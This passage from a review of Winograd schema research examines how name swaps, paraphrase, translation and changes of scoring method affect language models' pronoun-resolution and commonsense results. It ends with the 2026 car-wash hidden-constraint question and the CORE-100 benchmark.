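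This shows that much of RoBERTa's accuracy without fine-tuning depended on the particular nouns and names, but not that RoBERTa had memorised the sentences. Abdou and colleagues scored the pretrained models by filling the gap left by the pronoun, and that score depends partly on how common a name is and how many tokens it has. "John" is far more common than "Jad", so the new names could change the answer even if the model had never seen the original. They did not use partial scoring, which leaves out the candidate's own probability and might have given more stable answers.

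People's accuracy also fell, averaging 3.8 points lower across the seven changes than on the original versions of the same sentences. BERT's fell by 1.3 points and RoBERTa's by 5.2. Abdou and colleagues pointed out that BERT's accuracy had less room to fall because it started nearer to chance. They found a clearer difference in stability, which averaged 94.3% for people and between 75% and 81% for the three pretrained models.

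People had most trouble with passives and added clauses, which make sentences harder to follow. Some of the new sentences were also clumsy. The example with an added clause begins "Sid, which we had seen on the discussion panel with Chris", which is ungrammatical and introduces a third man. Three linguistics students later reviewed 99 changed sentences that most workers had got wrong. They judged ten too ambiguous to answer and gave the intended answer for 67 of the rest, so inattention probably caused most of the human errors.

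Fine-tuning removed most of the instability. RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande was 95.2% stable on average, about the same as people. Its accuracy was slightly higher with new names than with the original ones, so what it had learned wasn't tied to the original names. It did worst on passives and added clauses. Abdou and colleagues found that only about 5% of WinoGrande's training problems contain a passive and 6.5% contain a relative clause.

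With smaller training sets of 160 or 640 problems, the model stayed near chance, but with 2,558 it already did much better than RoBERTa without fine-tuning. The training may have taught the model which facts matter, or mainly to ignore names, which are interchangeable in most WinoGrande problems about people.

### Swapping the candidates

Replacing a name with a new one introduces a word with its own frequency. Trichelair and colleagues avoided this by swapping the two candidates already in the sentence. In one schema sentence, Emma doesn't pass Janie the ball "although she saw that she was open". After the swap, Janie doesn't pass Emma the ball. The words are the same, but the first "she" now refers to Janie instead of Emma.

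Some schemas stop making sense after the swap, such as one that would have someone walking with ankles because of broken crutches. Three native English speakers checked the swapped versions, and Trichelair and colleagues kept the 131 that all three accepted. They reported each system's accuracy before and after the swap, and its consistency, which is the share of sentences in which the system changed its answer as it should.

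The table shows how many sentences each system got right both times, calculated from these three figures in the same way as for twins. A system that guessed would get about 33 sentences right both times, get about 33 wrong both times and choose the same noun twice in about 65.

| System | Before the swap | After the swap | Right both times | Wrong both times | Same noun twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
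| One recurrent model | 55.0% | 54.2% | 43 | 31 | 57 |
| Ten recurrent models | 58.8% | 49.6% | 34 | 23 | 74 |
| Fourteen recurrent models | 63.4% | 53.4% | 40 | 18 | 73 |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters, full scoring | 54.2% | 54.2% | 23 | 12 | 96 |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters, partial scoring | 59.5% | 52.7% | 40 | 24 | 67 |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters, full scoring | 62.6% | 55.0% | 41 | 18 | 72 |
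| GPT-2, 774 million parameters, partial scoring | 67.9% | 61.8% | 61 | 22 | 48 |

The fourteen-model ensemble picked the same noun in 73 of the 131 sentences, so its answer often depended more on the noun itself than on the noun's role in the sentence. The smaller GPT-2 model picked the same noun 96 times with full scoring but only 67 times with partial scoring. We would expect this difference if full scoring favors frequent nouns wherever they appear.

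A preference for certain nouns does not by itself explain why accuracy fell. A model that prefers "Emma" to "Janie" for no relevant reason will be right in one version of the sentence and wrong in the other, so over many sentences it should be right about as often after the swap as before. A fall means that the model's preferences suited the original sentences better than the swapped ones. Memory of the original sentences could cause that, and so could associations that the schema writers left in by accident.

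Trichelair and colleagues concluded from the falls in accuracy that the ensembles and the smaller GPT-2 model with partial scoring had overfitted to the test set. "Overfitted" is an odd word for models that were not trained on the test, and the falls are not very reliable. The fourteen-model ensemble got 13 fewer sentences right after the swap. It picked the same noun both before and after the swap in 73 sentences. If its preferences were unrelated to the original arrangement, a difference of at least 13 in either direction would occur more than one time in ten. With partial scoring, the larger GPT-2 model got only eight fewer sentences right. It was still right 61.8% of the time after the swap, and was right both times in 61 sentences, nearly twice as many as guessing would produce. The larger model therefore relied less on particular nouns, although it still picked the same one in more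 than a third of the sentences.

### A paraphrased WinoGrande

*WinoWhat* changes WinoGrande more drastically. Five language models suggested paraphrases of each validation problem, with the blank moved to the end of the sentence. The researchers chose the best paraphrase of each problem, editing it by hand in 433 cases. In this style, the trophy problem might become "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, and the thing that is too big is the ___". The researchers dropped about a hundred problems whose originals were faulty or doubtful. Three of the researchers then checked 100 paraphrases, and all three accepted 85.

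To study memorization, they also paraphrased a sample of 100 sentences from WSC273 and 100 from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers are not public. They scored the original problems with partial scoring. The paraphrases have no words after the blank, so for these they compared the probabilities of the two candidates themselves. The table shows accuracy before and after paraphrasing for the largest or best model in each series.

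| Model | WinoGrande validation | WinoGrande test sample | WSC273 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 65B | 77% → 67% | 79% → 69% | 91% → 68% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 78% → 70% | 79% → 70% | 88% → 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% → 68% | 73% → 64% | 86% → 58% |
| OPT 66B | 69% → 58% | 71% → 52% | 82% → 58% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% → 52% | 61% → 60% | 79% → 49% |

All 18 models scored lower on the paraphrased validation set, by about nine points on average. The researchers interpret this as evidence that models rely on memory or on accidental cues in the dataset instead of reasoning. But they acknowledge that the wording and the scoring changed together, so either could have caused the drop. They planned a third version that would reword the sentences without moving the blank.

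The change of scoring could considerably lower accuracy on the paraphrases. The paper argues that scoring the candidate is a purer measure, because partial scoring also depends on how natural the continuation sounds. But scoring the candidate means comparing the candidates' own probabilities, which is the problem partial scoring was designed to avoid. A model with the probabilities in the worked trophy example gets the original right with partial scoring but could get the paraphrase wrong with candidate scoring, even though it has the same information both times. Dividing each candidate's probability by its probability in a neutral sentence would reduce this effect, but the paper does not report trying that.

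The paper acknowledges that some paraphrases were also slightly less natural than the originals. Even on the originals, Gemma 2 27B scored 66%, below the 74% of the smaller Gemma 2 9B and far below the 83.7% that its developers reported, so something in the set-up may have lowered its score.

To check for memorization, the researchers searched two open training collections, the Pile and RedPajama, for whole validation problems. They found none in the Pile and 22 (1.7%) in RedPajama, each appearing once, in an academic paper. The LLaMA 1 models did not do significantly better on those 22 than on the others, with p-values between 0.054 and 0.267. A sample of 22 is too small to rule out a moderate effect on those problems, but so few could hardly affect the total score.

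Pythia gives the clearest result. A search found no exact copies of the validation problems in its training text, yet the 12-billion-parameter model lost 11 points when the researchers paraphrased the problems, so exact copies cannot explain the loss. The search would have missed reworded copies, but large numbers of them seem unlikely because the problems were crowdsourced and have never been as famous as the original schemas.

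On the sample of older schemas from WSC273, the 18 models lost an average of 24 points, about three quarters of their advantage over guessing, compared with about half on the WinoGrande validation set. The researchers expected a larger fall on WSC273 because so many of its sentences are in training text, and memory may well explain part of the difference. Yet the LLaMA 1 models, trained on text containing about 58% of the schemas, lost an average of 25 points, while the Pythia models, trained on text containing about 30%, lost 24. If memory caused most of the fall, the gap between the two groups should have been larger.

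### Translation into Estonian

Translating a problem changes nearly every word but keeps the situation. Ojastu and colleagues had a translation student and a professional translator put WinoGrande's 1,767 test problems into Estonian. They replaced English names with Estonian ones and adapted 53 problems to Estonian life. In one, a woman who often sees cacti because she lives in the desert instead sees junipers because she lives on an island. Two people who answered the Estonian problems gave the intended answer 95% and 92% of the time.

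Five proprietary models from 2025 averaged 88.2% on problems in English and 87.8% on their Estonian translations. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 94.7% and 93.7%. The models gave answers after seeing three solved examples, so these are not ranking scores, but they still help show whether success depends on the English wording. These models cannot have depended much on remembering English sentences word for word, although a model might still connect a translated problem with its English original.

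The average for four large open models fell further, from 80.3% to 74.8%, but the models differed widely. Qwen 2.5-72B dropped from 83.4% to 71.4%, while Gemma 3-27B rose from 73.6% to 74.6%. Qwen's drop could equally mean that it relied on familiar English phrases or that its Estonian is poor. Gemma's result shows that the translated problems are not harder for every model.

Faults in the problems also affect these comparisons. The translators corrected the 89 English problems that were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked. On these problems, the four open models averaged 56.5% in the original English, near chance, and 73.0% in the corrected Estonian. The corrections therefore made the Estonian test slightly easier and hid part of the drop in accuracy. On the 1,617 problems that needed neither correction nor cultural adaptation and that the annotators found clear, the same models averaged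 81.3% in English and 74.7% in Estonian, a drop of 6.6 points instead of 5.5.

Ojastu and colleagues also had OpenAI models translate the test, and scores on those versions were even lower than on the human translation. The proprietary models averaged about 81%, seven points below their English average. Their scores on the human translation show that most of this drop came from the machine translation rather than from weaker commonsense reasoning outside English. For example, in one English problem Jessica's dog bites Christine's cat, but in the machine translation the cat bites the dog, so it is no longer clear who should be sorry.

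One of the translators compared the 1,617 clear problems with their machine translations and found that the translations made with a simple prompt changed the meaning of 246, or 15.2%. On those problems, the open models averaged 66.1% with the machine translation and 77.9% with the human one. Where the meaning was preserved, the gap was smaller, at 70.8% and 74.1%. Estonian nouns have 14 cases, and the machine translation often gave the candidates in a form that didn't fit the blank, which may account for some of the remaining gap. Translation errors could also make a problem easier. In a sentence about beans and meat, the verb in the machine translation agreed only with "meat", the right answer, so a model could solve the problem by grammar alone.

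## Whether success on schemas carries over to other commonsense tasks

A model that has learned from text why a trophy won't fit in a suitcase should be able to use the same knowledge to plan how to load a van. Kocijan and colleagues doubt that success on schemas shows this wider ability.

### Telling good reasons from bad ones

One way to test whether success carries over is to keep the schemas but ask about the reasons behind the answers. For *WinoWhy*, Zhang, Zhao and Song (2020) had online workers explain the answer to every sentence in WSC273, which produced 1,365 reasons. *WinoWhy* also pairs each sentence with the reasons people gave for its twin and five written by GPT-2. Five workers then voted on each of the 4,095 candidates. The final test contains the 1,270 reasons that at least four workers accepted and the 1,595 that at most one accepted.

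In "The fish ate the worm. It was hungry," a good reason for choosing the fish is that hungry things tend to eat. The fact that the worm is being eaten is a bad reason, because it explains the answer to the other sentence in the pair, "The fish ate the worm. It was tasty."

To test a model, Zhang and colleagues joined the sentence, its correct answer and a candidate reason into one text. They counted the reason as accepted if the model gave the text a probability above a threshold. For each model, they used the threshold that gave the best accuracy. A high enough threshold rejects every reason, which is correct 55.7% of the time, so no model could score lower.

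| Model | WSC273 | WinoWhy |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting every reason | – | 55.7% |
| BERT-large | 61.9% | 56.1% |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters, partial scoring | 53.5% | 56.4% |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters, partial scoring | 69.2% | 55.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 52.8% | 55.7% |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 87.5% | 58.2% |

The larger GPT-2 model resolved 189 schema sentences correctly, but when judging reasons for the answers, it got only three more right than a program that rejects every reason. Even the fine-tuned RoBERTa got only 72 more right than that program. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models could answer schemas without fully understanding the reasons.

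WinoWhy's scoring method makes this conclusion doubtful. Probability ranking compares two versions of one sentence, so most of what affects their probabilities cancels out. WinoWhy instead applies a single threshold to thousands of texts that differ in length, subject and wording. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues found that pooling unrelated sentences made it hard to separate even grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A model could therefore have useful information about the reasons and still fail on WinoWhy.

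GPT-2 was also at a disadvantage because it had generated a third of the candidate reasons, and Zhang and colleagues had picked these by searching for continuations to which it assigned high probability. Most of them were bad, so a high probability from GPT-2 was partly a sign of a bad reason. A fairer method would keep the reason the same and change the answer before it. For example, "Hungry things tend to eat" should be more probable after "it refers to the fish because" than after "it refers to the worm because".

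Even that wouldn't work for the trophy schema. Zhang and colleagues noticed that "only small objects can fit into large objects" is a plausible reason for the answers to both twins. The hard part is applying that fact to the sentence.

They also trained classifiers on the labelled reasons. The best one, built on BERT, reached 77.8%, while a simpler network that used word vectors reached 64.9%. BERT's pretraining evidently helped, but we can't tell whether it helped with common sense. A classifier could correctly label many of the bad reasons just by recognising GPT-2's writing, which sometimes included junk such as a stray set of initials.

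Larger models did only slightly better. HyperAI's *Common Sense Reasoning On Big Bench Winowhy*, a table of published results, lists four models from 2021 and 2022, each given five solved examples. Gopher (280 billion parameters) scored 56.7%, Chinchilla (70 billion) scored 62.5%, and two versions of PaLM scored 61.0% (62 billion) and 65.9% (540 billion). Gopher and the larger PaLM are bigger than GPT-3, which had already scored 88.3% on WSC273. He, Huang and colleagues (2021) built *WinoLogic*, a logic-based test around the schemas, and likewise concluded that people might have overestimated the models' reasoning.

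These results are good evidence that models of that period were much worse at judging explanations than at choosing antecedents. We can't infer anything from them about current models, which are several generations newer.

### Probability as a measure of plausibility

Ranking works on schemas only if the more sensible reading gets the higher probability. Michaelov and colleagues, whose parking-ticket sentences came up earlier, tested when this holds. They varied how typical an event was and how closely the last word was related to the rest of the sentence. For example, one set of sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the". The table shows how often models gave the possible ending a higher probability than the impossible one, from the worst model to the best.

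| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical) | stamp (unrelated) | 95–100% |
| doctor (typical) | medication (related) | 86–98% |
| patient (unusual, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 87–99% |
| patient (unusual, related) | medication (related) | 69–79% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 68–85% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | medication (related) | 17–43% |

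The models usually ranked endings like "medication" below ones like "doctor" but above ones like "guest", even though a guest could discover a cure and a medication can't. The models would therefore appear to distinguish things that can discover a cure from things that can't if we tested only the first kind of pair, but not if we tested only the second.

The models may still be predicting text well. People seldom write about guests who discover cures, and a sentence that links a cure with a medication may be more common, even if it is loosely worded. A good estimate of what people write can therefore be a poor guide to what can happen. People who rated the English sentences did find the impossible ones less plausible than the possible ones.

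Most schemas describe ordinary events, such as packing a suitcase or thanking someone for help. The right reading is usually also the typical one, so a high score is weak evidence of how a model would rank unusual events. Everyday reasoning often involves unusual events. Someone who forgets a pillow on a camping trip can see that an old sweater stuffed with leaves would work as a pillow but one filled with water would not, although few people have written about either.

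Michaelov and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Jones and others tested models that did well at ranking on endings like these. GPT-3 gave the unusual but workable endings a higher probability on average than the unworkable ones, while BERT and RoBERTa did not do so consistently. Jones and others didn't report how many comparisons GPT-3 got right, so we can't tell how reliable it was. Still, the endings were balanced so that relatedness gave no help, so the result is one of the better signs that GPT-3's knowledge of objects extended to tasks other than resolving pronouns.

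The cure and parking-ticket sentences test only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does something that only a person or animal can do. Each comparison also uses only 154 English pairs. Still, these are base models, scored without questions or instructions, so the results are more relevant to probability ranking than results from chat assistants.

### Comparing probabilities and asking questions

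A chat assistant might correctly answer "no" when asked whether a medication can discover a cure, even if its base model gave the wrong sentence a higher probability. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared prompting a model with measuring the probabilities it assigns to text.

One of their experiments used 395 sentence pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". For the direct measurement, they gave the model "The archer released the" and compared the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview". For the prompted measurement, they asked the model which of the two words was more likely to come next, then compared the probabilities of the two words as answers. They tried three wordings of the question on six models, up to GPT-3.5, without giving any solved examples.

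In this experiment and three others, on predicting words and judging grammar, measuring probabilities directly nearly always worked as well as asking the model, or better. The plausibility pairs were a partial exception, because the two GPT-3.5 models did relatively well on them with one form of the question. The results of the two methods also agreed less as the question became less like ordinary next-word prediction.

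To answer a question about a sentence, a model must assign the right probabilities to the sentence, interpret the question, and report the result. Hu and Levy therefore argue that a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. They compare this to linguists' distinction between competence (what a speaker knows about a language) and performance (what the speaker does on a particular occasion).

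The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this distinction for language models. He argues that a person who misreads a sentence can recover with more time, but more time doesn't help a model, so its errors reflect its competence. This argument was reasonable for models that answer at once, but it is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, because the extra text gives them a chance to correct themselves. GPT-4's pair accuracy on schemas rose by 16 points when Yamakoshi and colleagues let it reason first.

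Asking a model directly can also avoid some faults of ranking. When GPT-3 chose between "USA" and "Canada" by probability, its choice depended on how common the spelling was. Hu and Levy instead asked models grammar questions with "1" or "2" as the answer, so the wording of each option didn't affect the probability of the answer. A model can still prefer one number to the other, so they averaged over both orders of the options.

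Developers have since trained models much more thoroughly to answer questions, so the advantage that Hu and Levy found for direct measurement may have shrunk or disappeared. This is hard to test with the leading models. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide the necessary probabilities.

Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* that when a model is tested by asking it questions, its score also depends on the form of the question. They gave GPT-4o 300 short deduction problems in several formats. It got 82% right when it had to supply the answer. When it had to judge whether a proposed answer was true, it got 68% right if the proposal was correct and 97% right if the proposal was wrong. Its written reasoning about the wrong proposals was fully correct only 68% of the time,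 so on more than a quarter of them it reached the right answer with faulty reasoning. These problems test deduction rather than everyday knowledge, but a model could also reach right answers through faulty reasoning on a commonsense test with two options.

### Constraints that nobody states

In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? They have to drive, because the car must be there, but all four assistants in the original post recommended walking. In a follow-up test of 53 models, only five answered correctly every time. The question resembles a schema because the reader has to supply an unstated everyday fact.

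A model that answers "drive" may have taken this fact into account, or it may just tend to recommend driving. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities as Levesque and his co-authors did with twins. It pairs each question with a version without the constraint. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk, so a model that still recommends driving gets no credit for its first answer.

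They began by measuring probabilities in seven open models. They asked about a car wash at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and compared the probabilities of WALK and DRIVE as the final answer. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where people would walk if it was near and drive if it was far. Let s(d) be the logarithm of the probability of WALK divided by that of DRIVE at distance d. They found that, roughly:

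s(d) for the car wash = s(d) for the coffee shop + δ

Here δ is negative and about the same at every distance. If a model's answer depended entirely on the need to bring the car, s(d) for the car wash would be negative and unaffected by distance. Instead, in all seven models, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way on both trips.

The value of δ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1, so the car-wash question multiplied the odds of driving by between about 7 and 24,000. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models still preferred walking, by average odds of between 9 to 1 and about a million to 1. Similarly, in the direction test, the special word often moved ALBERT's preference the right way but not far enough to change its choice. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving because it had only a weak preference for walking in the first place, even to a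 coffee shop 10 metres away. The constraint did not have an unusually strong effect on it.

Some of δ may come from word association. The word "car" in the car-wash question could make "drive" more probable even if the model had no information about what a car wash does.

The main experiment controls the wording more tightly by using 100 pairs of everyday scenarios, called CORE-100, in which the two versions differ by a small edit. One edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Before testing any model, Li and colleagues had five people judge each version, and kept only scenarios in which at least four agreed on the action and the edit reversed it. Ten models then chose between two actions, seven times for each version. The table shows how often some of them chose the action that the constraint requires.

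| Who answered | Constraint present | Constraint absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 83 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| People | 96% | 10% | 87 points |

The difference in the last column is R − W from the earlier identity, the share of pairs with both answers right minus the share with both wrong. Almost no pairs had both answers wrong, so the difference is close to pair accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, usually answered both versions correctly in about 81 of the 100 scenarios. In the other 19, it usually acted as if the constraint still applied. Those errors don't affect the first column, where its score is perfect.

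The best model did about as well as people. The human scores are somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues used the same judgements to choose the scenarios and left out those on which people disagreed.

Most of the constraints the models missed were of the car-wash type, where something has to be present at the destination. On questions of this type, the models chose the required action 73% of the time, compared with 92% or more for every other type. When someone wanted new tyres fitted at a shop across the street, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

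Stating the fact helped the models that had not used it. When Li and colleagues added a clause saying that the couch was far too heavy to carry, Llama 4 Scout chose the required action 16 points more often than when they added an irrelevant clause about the couch's cover. This suggests that weaker models can sometimes infer what follows from a fact but don't retrieve the fact unless it is stated. Kocijan and colleagues had this kind of failure in mind when they doubted that success on schemas would transfer.

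General advice to reason carefully helped much less. Li and colleagues tried three prompts, including "think step by step" and an instruction to list the conditions for success, on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved the difference between the two versions, and that gain was four points. The models ran with their default reasoning settings, so some may already have been reasoning this way without the prompts.

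### Commonsense performance in 2025 and 2026

When ChatGPT was new, Kocijan and colleagues wrote that there was "little evidence" that language models could do commonsense reasoning "consistently well". The "little evidence" part is now out of date, because there is plenty of evidence that the best models can reason well about ordinary situations. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched people on CORE-100, and GPT-5.2 did better than people on Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday problems.

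The word "consistently" is harder to dismiss, because a model that handles nearly every hidden constraint but then tells someone to walk to get their tyres changed is not reliable in the way a sensible person is. People also make mistakes, as the soup and stove problems showed, but they seldom make that one. The models in CORE-100 are from July 2026 or earlier, and later ones may do better, particularly since the car-wash question is now famous.

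Scores on older commonsense tests can no longer show whether success on Winograd schemas carries over to other commonsense tasks. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the results that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published for 52 tests up to August 2025. At least one model had reached 80% on each of 27 tests, including most of the tests of commonsense and logical reasoning. None of the companies had adopted a new commonsense test since 2023.

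Deveci and Ataman also found that when a model improved on one test of a given type, it generally improved on the others of that type. We would expect this if commonsense ability carries over between tasks, but it could also happen if each new model had seen more of the test questions during training. Deveci and Ataman found that scores often fell again on harder new tests.

Kocijan and colleagues doubted that any collection of short, similar questions could be an adequate test. They suggested longer tasks, such as answering open questions about a document or carrying out a new job from spoken or written instructions. The results are hard to mark, and using a model to mark them creates other problems. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark answers from CORE-100. When its instructions described the constraint, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to scenarios where the constraint had been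 removed. It made no errors in marking 480 answers when its instructions gave only the question and the correct answer.

We can't use the abilities of newer models to judge what probability ranking showed between 2018 and 2020. The models of 2026 have had extra training in answering questions, and many of them reason in writing first. If one of them correctly plans how to load a van, that doesn't show whether GPT-3, which ranked the trophy sentences without such training or written reasoning, could have used the same facts about size to plan the loading.
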